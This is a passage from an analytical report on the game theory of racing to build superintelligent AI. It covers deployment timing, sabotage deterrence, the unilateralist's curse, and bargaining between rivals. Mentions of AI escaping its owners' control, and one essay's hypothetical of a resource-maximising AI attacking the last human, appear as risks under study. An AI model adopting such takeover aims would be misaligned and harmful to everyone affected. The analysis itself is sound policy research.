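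Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states defeats its own purpose. They accept the usual case for racing, in which superintelligent AI gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states know this and put their own survival first. A state that is about to lose therefore has a strong reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project is finished. It might instead keep up by spying, but then the leader gains little from its effort. An AI that could defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow the democracy the project was meant to defend.

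Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their printed table swaps the last two numbers, which would make holding back best whatever the rival did. The order given here fits their argument.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it is at least 89% sure that its rival will race.

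They also describe a case in which a state that cares only about survival still races. In this case, the United States is 90% sure that it can control a superintelligent AI. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. The United States therefore builds the AI, because building it carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and not building it carries a 20% chance.

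This conclusion depends on what the state thinks of its rival. The United States would do better to wait if China were equally likely to keep control of its AI and if the United States valued life under Chinese dominance at more than about 0.56 of its present security. Other dangers of racing could also change the answer. If building the AI brought an extra 10% risk of war and another 10% risk of dictatorship at home, both as bad as defeat, the chance of a good outcome would fall from 90% to 73%, below the 80% chance from waiting.

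### What the disagreement turns on

All these models treat a catastrophe as a loss for everyone. They differ mainly in what a competitor gets by holding back, and in how much worse it is to come second.

| Model | Value of catastrophe | Value of second place | Result of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | A loss of any size, equal for both | A share of the prize, close to zero by default | The rival deploys an equally dangerous AI |
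| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A loss for every firm, whether or not it races | Far less than first place | Other firms race on, though a credible commitment slows them |
| Gan | Everyone's business is worth nothing | A quarter of what the winner has | The risk falls, but most of the benefit goes to others |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms' profits end | Continuing but lower profits | The leader can remove the danger for a time |
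| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | A loss that may exceed the value of winning | Anything from nothing to as much as the winner gets | The state may still win, and safely |
| Katzke and Futerman | The worst outcome | As bad as catastrophe if the rival dominates | Both states stay secure if the rival also holds back |

The suicide region model applies when a competitor is sure that someone is about to deploy. The models with more hopeful conclusions cover earlier stages, when rivals can still react or agree to stop. They could all describe the same race at different times. Fear of catastrophe might make an early agreement work, but if that agreement had failed, the same fear might have no effect in the final week.

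A competitor's choice therefore depends heavily on what it believes its rival will do, as in Katzke and Futerman's illustration. In the moratorium model, with two equal states, a winner who takes all and a C of 5, a state should pause unless it is about 80% sure that its rival will race. Monitoring can raise or lower this belief. *Strategic Preemption* notes that proof that a rival is years from success would let the leader take its time, while proof that the rival is about to deploy could provoke a desperate attempt to deploy first.

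The models also differ on whether a smaller AI disaster would slow the race by serving as a warning. *Strategic Preemption* predicts that it would not, since a larger D still cancels out. But in the moratorium model, two equal states in a race that neither wants to stop alone could sustain a mutual pause if a warning raised C from 1 to 3. A warning is more likely to help if it comes while the competitors still have time to respond to one another.

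### Races with people and language models

Two experiments from 2026 tested how people and language models behave in a simplified race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a technology company. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company one step forward and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, and the two split the prize if they were tied.

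The winner risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. One who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. A company that came second faced no setback. The table shows what players could expect from a race of average length, nine rounds, if each made the same choice in every round.

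| Maximum setback risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe pays more whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player earns more by matching a rival that always plays Safe or always plays Unsafe. A player trying to maximize average earnings would therefore care a great deal about the rival's likely choice at these higher risks.

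People chose Unsafe almost equally often whether the maximum was 60% or 90% (t = −0.01), and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced. Before the study, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would take fewer risks when the maximum was 90%, and that their general willingness to gamble would predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that people copied risky rivals. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead reduced the odds of Unsafe by about 26%, which was barely significant (p = 0.048).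 The effect was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices, and after a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated odds of Unsafe rose slightly with the lead. Because the analysis was exploratory, a new experiment would need to confirm these patterns.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and collected 60 sequences of play from each. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to gamble, it chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50%) than when it was leading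 (63%).

Such choices probably do not reflect a considered strategy. Pham and colleagues tested how well another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. When they gave it a card with the correct arithmetic for each round, its rate of Unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%, although the margins of error overlapped. Even changing the labels of the two options affected some of its choices.

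Neither experiment closely resembles a choice about extinction. The players competed for modest amounts of money, and a winner who suffered a setback lost only what it had earned. The loser faced no risk of a setback, whereas a shared catastrophe would harm everyone. In the 90% group, the best reply to a rival that always chose Unsafe was to try to come second. In a nine-round race, a player who chose Safe once and Unsafe thereafter would finish half a step behind and keep about 17 units, while a player who matched the rival throughout could expect 7. The experiments offer some evidence that people imitate a rival's risk-taking, which matters for a real race. They don't show whether players have linear or satiable values, because 100 units of prize money is not enough to satisfy anyone's wants.

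### What linear values add

Suppose each state in the suicide region example wants only a tenth of the prize. If the follower gets nothing, each state has exactly as much reason to deploy first as a state that values resources linearly. The United States that Katzke and Futerman describe wants even less, only to survive, and it still builds the AI.

The difference appears when someone tries to stop the race by offering the loser a share. With a prize of 100 and the other numbers as before, states that are satisfied with a tenth stop competing once the loser is guaranteed a tenth. States with linear values stop only when the loser gets 46%. States with square-root values need almost as much, 44%, even though concave values made actors much more cautious when a deal could keep them safe. In this model, losing the race doesn't make a state safer, because the danger is the same whoever deploys.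 A state therefore compares only what the winner and the loser get, and because it gives up little by deploying, even a small difference makes it worth being first.

Linear values also make a lasting ban on superintelligent AI less attractive. In the moratorium model, two equal states that pause each still have an even chance of eventually winning everything, whereas under a permanent ban nobody wins. A state with satiable values that already has nearly all it wants would value the ban at close to 1 and have no reason to break it. A linear-value state would value it at close to 0, because its present resources are a negligible fraction of what it could gain. Even if it were certain its rival would comply, it would break the ban unless C was above about 5.7, compared with 1.6 for a pause.

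Such a state loses little from a temporary pause if it is patient, and Fudenberg and Koh find that more patient firms are more willing to hold back. But patience can't make up for losing the prize altogether.

An actor that cares only about resources, and so fears extinction no more than defeat, has a C of 0 when the winner takes all. It would race even during a temporary pause, since racing against a paused rival raises its chance of a safe win from 50% to 69%. It would also be outside the suicide region in the first example. It would lose almost nothing from extinction compared with the prize, so deploying first would be worth about 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55, a large gain by its own standards. This actor would race even if it completely trusted its rival to hold back, whereas states that fear catastrophe might stop racing once they could verify that their rivals had stopped.

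## When would such an actor deploy a powerful AI alone?

Suppose one project has pulled ahead, and its AI is powerful enough to give it total control. The project can deploy the system now or wait while researchers make it safer. If no rival can catch up, an actor with linear values and enough patience has a stronger reason to wait than almost anyone else, but a rival close behind can give it reason to deploy now instead.

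### Waiting with a secure lead

The case for waiting comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which first gives a reason to hurry. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so every year that civilisation stays on Earth wastes resources that could have supported good lives. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains 10^13 stars and that each could sustain 10^10 people. On those figures, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second of delay.

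Bostrom nevertheless concluded that a utilitarian should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while actions today could shift the date of expansion by only years or decades. If the resources stay usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of them, which is about as bad as a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of losing everything. Bostrom judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

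The same reasoning applies to any linear-value actor that doesn't care when its resources come into use. The worked examples in this section are again this report's own. Suppose deploying today carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, and each year of safety work removes a quarter of the remaining risk, so the risk is 30% after one year and about 23% after two. If each year of delay loses a billionth of the prize and nothing else can go wrong, the actor waits about 64 years, until the risk is around four in a billion.

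*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of deploying a superintelligent system with the danger of living without one, since a safe system could protect humanity from threats such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. Waiting is better as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe deployment exceeds the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that background risk is 0.1% a year, the leader in the example waits about 16 years and deploys at a risk of 0.4%.

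Impatience shortens the wait further. Even with no background risk, an actor that values outcomes 3% less for each year of delay would deploy after five years, at a risk of just over 9%. A leader who wants to exercise control in person must also still be alive and in office when the AI is deployed.

People who mainly want long lives for themselves have more reason to hurry than a patient linear-value actor. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. In the paper's simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Deploying immediately would then raise life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 97%.

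That figure compares deploying now with never deploying. If waiting makes the AI safer, the same approach favours launching at a much lower risk. With the 40% starting risk and the rate of safety progress used above, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of 5.7 years and a risk of about 8% at launch. Even this delay may be too short, because the model has one person in 40 dying each year, or about 200 million people, whereas the paper's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people die late in life. With the lower death rate, the best delay is nearly ten years and the risk at launch is about 2%.

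Bostrom advises reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. Researchers could make unusually fast progress during the pause because they would then have the actual system to study. His advice is not meant for someone who cares mainly about the distant future. According to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he had planned to analyse timing from that perspective too, but left it for later work that "might never get done".

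### A rival close behind

Few front-runners would have decades to spare. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom says one of the more attractive kinds of pause is for a front-runner to use its lead to take extra precautions, but this pause ends when a competitor catches up. He thought it was unclear who was ahead at the time, and estimated any lead at a few months.

Return to the first year of the example, with a 40% risk now and 30% after a year. Deploying now is worth 0.6 to the leader. Waiting is worth 0.7 if no rival moves first. If s is the chance that a rival takes control during the year, and v is what the leader thinks the future is worth in the rival's hands, waiting is worth (1 − s) × 0.7 + s × v. The leader should therefore wait only if

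s < 0.1 / (0.7 − v).

The limit is about 14% for a leader with a v of 0, 25% for one with a v of 0.3, and 50% for one with a v of 0.5. A leader with a v of 0.6 or more would wait even if it were certain to lose, because a safe future under its rival is at least as good as its own gamble.

These limits hold only if the rival takes control safely. If the rival's AI also carries a 40% risk, a v of 0.3 shrinks to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the limit falls from 25% to 19%.

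How much the leader values additional resources matters if the loser is sure to keep some. The table assumes that a victorious rival would leave the leader a tenth of all resources, and that the leader cares only about its own share.

| Values | Worth of the loser's tenth | Leader waits if the rival's chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| Convex (square of the share) | 0.01 | 14% |
| Linear | 0.10 | 17% |
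| Concave (square root of the share) | 0.32 | 26% |
| Satiated at a tenth | 1.00 | Waits whatever the chance |

Each further year of waiting also reduces the risk by less than the year before. If a rival has a 5% chance of taking control each year, a leader with a v of 0 waits three years and deploys at a risk of 17%. With a v of 0.3, it waits five years and deploys at a risk of just over 9%. So a small yearly chance of losing control to someone else is enough to remove most of the caution that a linear-value actor would show if it were secure.

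Fear of destruction can have the same effect on a government with no interest in other galaxies. Binder observes that most actors care more about their own survival than about humanity's, so the background risk that matters to them is higher. If safety improves by 10% a year, a background risk of 0.1% means humanity should deploy at a risk of about 1%. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would deploy at about 9%. Binder worries that publishing a safety technique could backfire by making the AI safe enough for that government to use but still too dangerous for everyone else. This could happen if the government would otherwise have waited a long time, but if it would have deployed at 9% within a year or two anyway, the technique probably still helps.

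### Sabotage

Rivals that see a deployment coming can also try to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the theory of *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), which Hendrycks proposed earlier that year with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect a great power that is falling behind to threaten the leader's project before it succeeds. Every state that knows this has a reason not to try for lasting dominance. The stand-off is named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

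The resemblance is loose, because MAIM relies on stopping the project rather than punishing it afterwards. The option to stop the project is one the trailing side lacks in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where a state can only lead or follow.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely such threats are to slow development in a scenario where the United States leads China. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would delay American development by at least six months, using anything from cyberattacks to missile strikes. If China did that, Delaney gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that all three would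 happen.

Critics doubt both the threat of sabotage and its effect. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that AI deterrence differs too much from nuclear deterrence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a co-author of a critique from the research organisation RAND, considers the basic threat not credible unless a state is prepared to use nuclear weapons. The RAND critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), objects that a state loses its programme whether it gives it up or suffers sabotage, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that sabotage is useful even if the state carries on, because the state must spend heavily on protecting its project and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions.

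Linear values strengthen the RAND objection. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for deterrence, one of which is that the threatened harm outweighs whatever the deterred party stands to gain. Delaney expects the United States to back down partly because surviving alongside China would satisfy most of its aims. That outcome would satisfy far less of what a government with linear values wants. Compared with what it could win, even losing half its cities would matter to it mainly if the loss reduced its chance of winning. Threats of punishment would therefore do little to deter such a government, and rivals could restrain it only if they were actually able to wreck the project.

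The risk of sabotage may even make the leader deploy sooner. If the leader has a v of 0 and a rival has a 10% chance of taking control during the year of waiting, waiting is worth 0.63, slightly more than the 0.6 from deploying now. But an attack during that year might leave the two sides level, with equal chances of winning and a 30% risk of catastrophe. That position is worth only 0.35 to the leader, so a 9% chance of such an attack is enough to make it deploy at once.

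Much depends on what would provoke rivals to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, which could start an intelligence explosion. A leader could then pause before the line without inviting sabotage, if its rivals could verify that it had not crossed it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that credible restraint by a leader could keep its rivals from becoming afraid enough to start a preventive war, though this would be hard if they were sure it was about to gain a decisive advantage.

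Protecting a project can also make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if data centres became too secure for covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

### The most willing actor decides

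Several projects may be able to deploy at about the same time, and catastrophe needs only one of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member wants what is best for all and acts on its own judgement. If the step is in fact harmful, and each of N members has an independent chance p of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that someone takes it is

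1 − (1 − p)^N.

With five projects and a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one deploys is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The members may be just as likely to underestimate the benefits as to overestimate them, but deployment depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be higher in a larger group. Auctions have a similar problem, the *winner's curse*, in which the bidder who most overrates an item wins it and pays too much. A real case occurred in Australia, where many people could have released rabbits into the wild. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

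The curse can also set off a race. If the leader in the deploy-or-wait example faces four other projects, each with a 10% chance of deploying within the year, the chance that at least one of them deploys is 34%. This is above the limits of 14% for a leader with a v of 0 and 25% for one with a v of 0.3, so either leader has reason to deploy first, even though each of the other projects will probably wait.

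Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that members of such a group share their evidence before anyone acts. If they can't communicate, each can assume it is the most optimistic member and require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In the paper's example, where estimates are typically off by 1 unit, a member of a group of two should act only if its estimated benefit is above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it is above 1. The group could also agree to follow a vote or an existing law, whatever its members privately think.

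Sharing evidence works less well when the members want different things. Suppose that the true risk of catastrophe is 40%, and that five projects each estimate it with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If each would deploy only at an estimated risk below 10%, there is an 11% chance that at least one deploys. If a linear-value actor with an acceptance threshold of 43% replaces one of them, the chance rises to 62%. If the five then pool their evidence and agree that the risk is 40%, the chance rises to 100%, because the linear-value actor will deploy even though the other four will hold back. Deploying is not a mistake by that actor's standards, so better information only removes its doubts, though a binding vote would still stop it.

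The actors in front may not be typical, either. Shulman and Armstrong expected the powers with the most optimistic estimates, or the most cavalier attitude to risk, to be more likely to take the lead. They also thought history offers little evidence of how leaders would choose. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but they calculated that this was extremely improbable, so nobody had to give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk of extinction.

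The main objection to the case against acting alone also comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that it is unclear whether a rule against such acts would have made the past better. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to argue against them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters more readily than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential to authority for other reasons. A simpler answer for AI is that, even if most unilateral acts turn out well, a society can learn from its mistakes and enjoy the successes only if it survives them all.

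### The people who did not agree

A vote among AI projects would exclude nearly everyone at risk. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg imagine a case in which two of the three agents able to take an action favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. They suggest that it might be morally better to let those people vote too. They also point out that some agents are unable to act only because they thought the action was wrong and never prepared for it. If only those able to deploy superintelligence could vote, a company that gave up building it because of the danger would have no vote.

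In the 2026 paper, Bostrom likens superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. But a surgeon normally has the patient's permission, while a leader deploying alone would be deciding for eight billion people. In the response *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's support for faster development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, older than most of the people whose lives the AI might extend, but worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before turning 65.

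Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had earlier proposed the *Risk Compensation Principle*, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by other people's activities, especially when nobody could compensate them after the harm occurred. Extinction is the extreme case because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so it has to be paid beforehand or in the outcomes where things go well.

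A linear-value actor could promise this while giving up very little. If it gave a ten-thousandth of all resources to the people now alive, they would be immensely rich, and the value of deploying now would fall only from 0.6 to 0.59994. Success would be far better for everyone else, but the actor would have almost no additional reason to be careful. Promising to make the survivors rich also doesn't mean that everyone has consented to the risk, since a person might refuse a 40% risk of death whatever the compensation.

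A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, might answer that delay also kills people who never agreed to it, because safe superintelligence might prevent most of the 62 million deaths that occur each year. By this reasoning, with no rival in sight, deploying now is better only when another year of safety work would cut the risk to the world's eight billion people by less than about 0.8 percentage points. In the example, a year of waiting cuts that risk by ten points, which saves 800 million lives on average.

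Another consequentialist answer is that a rule requiring everyone's consent would forbid most innovation. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn partly agree, warning that making innovators pay for the harm they risk, without rewarding them for the benefits they bring to others, could create worse incentives than doing neither. That concern is serious for a new drug or a new kind of power station, but it is a weaker defence of a bid for total control, because the winner can keep the benefits.

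A total utilitarian could also claim that the vast number of possible future lives outweighs the wishes of people alive today. But *Astronomical Waste* implies that this number is a reason to wait until a rival or some other danger makes waiting too risky. A leader with no rival might then wait longer than living people want. The secure linear-value actor in the earlier example waits 16 years, during which about a billion people would die at the present rate. Many of them might have chosen to deploy after six years with an 8% risk, and the leader would have made that decision for them too.

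## How large a share would make a deal acceptable?

A leader with a rival close behind could try to make a deal with the rival instead of deploying first. The two sides would then have to agree on how to divide the future. We assume for now that both sides keep their promises, so only the terms are in question.

### Why danger makes room for a deal

Political scientists have studied the same problem in war. War is destructive, so two states would both gain by agreeing beforehand on a settlement that reflects their strength. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they so often fail to do this. In his example, two players dividing $100 can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, and neither should accept less than that. The divisions that every party prefers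 to conflict form the *bargaining range*, which here includes any split that gives each player more than $30.

Fearon proved that a bargaining range always exists if the parties recognise that each has a single true probability of winning, are risk-neutral or risk-averse, and can divide the prize as finely as they like. A linear-value actor is risk-neutral, so linear values alone can't make a deal impossible.

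In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) assumes that fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, so a state with winning chance p values war at p(1 − d). Similarly, a linear-value actor with a v of 0 values an AI race at p(1 − r), where r is the risk of catastrophe. War destroys part of the prize for certain, while a race destroys either all of it or none, but an actor that ranks gambles by their expected value treats the two alike when r equals d.

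The following calculations about AI racers are this report's own. Suppose two linear-value actors have winning chances of 60% and 40%, a race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and both have a v of 0. Racing is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of all resources to the stronger actor and 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% to the weaker one. Together they need 80%, which leaves 20% to bargain over, so the stronger actor could get between 48% and 68%. The amount left over equals the risk of catastrophe because a race would lose that share of the resources on average. At a risk of 1%, they would have only 1% to bargain over. If the race were safe, the only acceptable division would be 60/40.

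The state in the opening example had an even chance of winning and faced a 40% risk of catastrophe, so it needed a share of at least 30% to accept a deal. If its rivals also had linear values, they needed 30% between them. They could therefore have offered the state up to 70% and still done at least as well as by racing, but they offered 10%, and the state refused. This fits the claim in *Against racing to AGI* that cooperation serves everyone's interests better than a race does, provided that the state's share falls between 30% and 70%.

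The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for choosing a point in the range, gives each linear-value party what it could expect to get by racing plus an equal part of what is left. In the 60/40 example, with a 20% risk, the parties get 58% and 42%. If the risk were 60%, they would get 54% and 46%, so a greater shared risk weakens the stronger side's bargaining position.

The parties' opinions of each other also change how much they have to divide. If both have a v of 0.3, each places some value on resources in the rival's hands, which a catastrophe would also destroy. They then need only 39% and 23%, which leaves 37% to divide. If both have a v of −0.5, they need 55% and 39%, which leaves less than 7%. At a v of −1, nothing is left however dangerous the race is, because a party that got half of everything would value the deal no more than extinction.

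If the deal also carries some risk, there is room for agreement only to the extent that racing is more dangerous. A 5% risk under the deal reduces the share left to bargain over from 20% to about 16%.

### When both sides expect to win

Suppose each of the two racers puts its own chance of winning at 70%. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, each demands a share of at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, and no division can give both that much. At that level of risk, no deal is acceptable to both once their estimates of winning add up to more than 125%. If both put the risk at 40%, each would need only 42%, and a deal would be possible again.

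Overconfidence about safety is less of an obstacle to a deal than overconfidence about winning. Even if both racers thought the risk of catastrophe was only 1%, the smallest shares they would accept would add up to 99%, as long as they agreed on each side's chances of winning. A deal acceptable to both would still be possible, though they would have little to gain from it.

Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate of each side's chance of winning. If two parties disagree, the cause must then be bias, a problem too complex for them to analyse reliably, or information that only one side has. In principle, they could compare what they know. But a party that seems more likely to win can demand a larger share, so each has a reason to exaggerate its chances, and neither can simply take the other's word. An AI company also has a reason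 for secrecy, because the evidence that would prove its lead may show its rivals how to catch up.

Uncertainty about a rival's strength can lead to a race even if nobody is overconfident. As Powell explains, a larger offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves less for the party making it. Suppose an actor thinks its rival's chance of winning is equally likely to be 30% or 50%, and the rival knows which. If racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, the rival will accept a share of 24% in the first case and 40% in the second. An offer of 40% is always accepted and leaves the actor 60%. An offer of 24% is accepted only half the time and leaves the actor 58% on average, so the actor offers 40%.

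At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the rival needs a share of either 27% or 45% to accept a deal. Offering 45% now leaves the actor only 55%, while offering 27% is worth 59% to the actor on average. The actor therefore offers 27% and accepts an even chance of a race. A race is more likely when it is less dangerous, because the actor has less to lose by bargaining hard.

### Lotteries instead of races

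Fearon assumes that the parties don't seek risk, but a party with convex values does. He compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler who keeps accepting bets that can be expected to destroy the state. He doubts that many leaders have been like this, though Hitler may have been. A Center on Long-Term Risk paper gives the example of an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. Half of all matter would make a brain only a quarter as valuable as the largest possible one, so the agent would prefer a 50% chance of getting all the matter to a guaranteed half. The paper describes such agents as rare but advises caution about them.

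The table shows the smallest shares that the 60% and 40% racers would accept at a 20% risk if both had the same kind of values. The last row assumes that value rises linearly with resources up to a tenth of the total and then stops rising.

| Values of both racers | Needed by the 60% racer | Needed by the 40% racer | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex (square of the share) | 69% | 57% | Nothing |
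| Linear | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| Concave (square root of the share) | 23% | 10% | 67% |
| Satiated at a tenth | 5% | 3% | 92% |

The convex racers' demands add up to 126%, and no fixed division would satisfy both unless the risk were about 50% or higher. Powell shows how such parties could still avoid a conflict. A war is in effect a destructive lottery for the prize, so both sides would do better to hold the same lottery without the damage. If the convex racers agree to a lottery that gives the first a 60% chance of everything and the second a 40% chance, it is worth 0.60 and 0.40 to them, compared with 0.48 and 0.32 for racing. Both would accept any lottery that gave the first racer a chance between 48% and 68% and the second the rest.

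A commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* proposes a similar deal for extremely convex agents, which could flip a coin weighted by their relative power and have the loser hand over everything. The essay describes an AI whose utility doubles with every added unit of resources. It has taken the whole world except for the last human's house, and the human has a bomb that would destroy the reachable universe. The AI attacks even though it will almost certainly fail. Another commenter points out that the human could have offered a lottery with slightly better odds of winning the house than the attack had, on condition that the AI give back the world if it lost. The AI would have preferred that to attacking.

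Random draws could also help if the prize were hard to divide. Rivals may not be able to share control of a single superintelligent AI, for example, even though they can share out stars. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. States find such arrangements harder. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon doubts that anyone thought of having the two candidates take turns, since this would have violated too many conventions to be workable at home. A government that proposed to stake its country's future on a draw would probably face even stronger objections.

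A linear-value actor would be as happy with such a draw as with the matching division. Most other people have good reason to prefer a division, because a draw would still put one party in total control.

### Small shares of a very large total

Satiable racers would settle for a few per cent, and most people outside the race would be content with far less. Bostrom and colleagues use the term *epsilon-magnanimity* for a future in which even wants with little support get a tiny fraction of all resources, as long as that is enough to satisfy them and nobody objects to them except over the resources they would use. (Mathematicians use the Greek letter epsilon for a very small quantity.) They imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its GDP would give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. It may not matter much whether such a state gives 0.1%, 1% or 10%, but it is crucial that it gives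 something.

Their other example is a planner who cares mostly about consumers and slightly about animals. In a poor country, the planner may allow factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. As the country grows richer, the planner eventually discourages it, because even a slight concern for animals then outweighs the benefit of cheaper meat. A planner who didn't care about animals at all would never discourage it.

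A linear-value actor would give up little by practicing epsilon-magnanimity if it won, but it would not accept the same offer from a rival. In the 60/40 example, the weaker racer would lose 99.7% of its expected value by accepting 0.1% instead of racing. Two linear-value racers that cared slightly about other people could set aside 1% for them from the 20% saved by not racing, and both would still do better than if they had raced.

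Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways to bring about such a future. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence, or at least one extremely powerful actor could be generous. A race for total control leaves only the second.

Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that a much larger total of resources could also make the rivals more willing to share. The growth has to be very large, because if resources grew by only half, each side would still have a strong incentive to seize most of the gain. Drexler adds that trying to take nearly everything could provoke a conflict in which both sides lose, and that one person can use some important goods, such as information, without leaving less for others.

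The two racers show how much this argument depends on logarithmic values. Suppose each holds half of today's resources and would keep them after a defeat or a catastrophe, an assumption that overstates their willingness to gamble. If the total grows a thousandfold, racers with logarithmic values and winning chances of 60% and 40% would accept shares as small as about 1.9% and 0.6%, respectively. If the total grows a millionfold, they would accept about 0.05% and 0.005%. Racers with linear values would need about 48% and 32% in both cases.

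Drexler recognises that logarithmic values don't describe people exactly. Someone with $100,000 a year would usually be far more eager to double it than to turn a windfall of $100 million into $200 million, although a logarithmic function values the two changes equally. If the value people place on extra wealth falls off even faster than the model assumes, they should be satisfied with a smaller share.

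Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that growth could also have the opposite effect. As people become enormously rich, they may turn to whichever of their preferences have the most slowly diminishing returns, and long reflection with AI advisers could lead more of them to linear moral views. The essay concludes that the timing of a bargain could matter a great deal. Today, many people might get most of what they want from goods they will soon have enough of. After that, their remaining wants may be much harder to satisfy. Drexler's argument therefore works best for a deal made before the parties become rich.

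### Pledging the winnings

Companies could also agree in advance to give part of any enormous profits to good causes, a pledge known as a *windfall clause*. Bova and colleagues added this pledge to the standard race model, in which the rival behind the leader limits how careful the leader can be.

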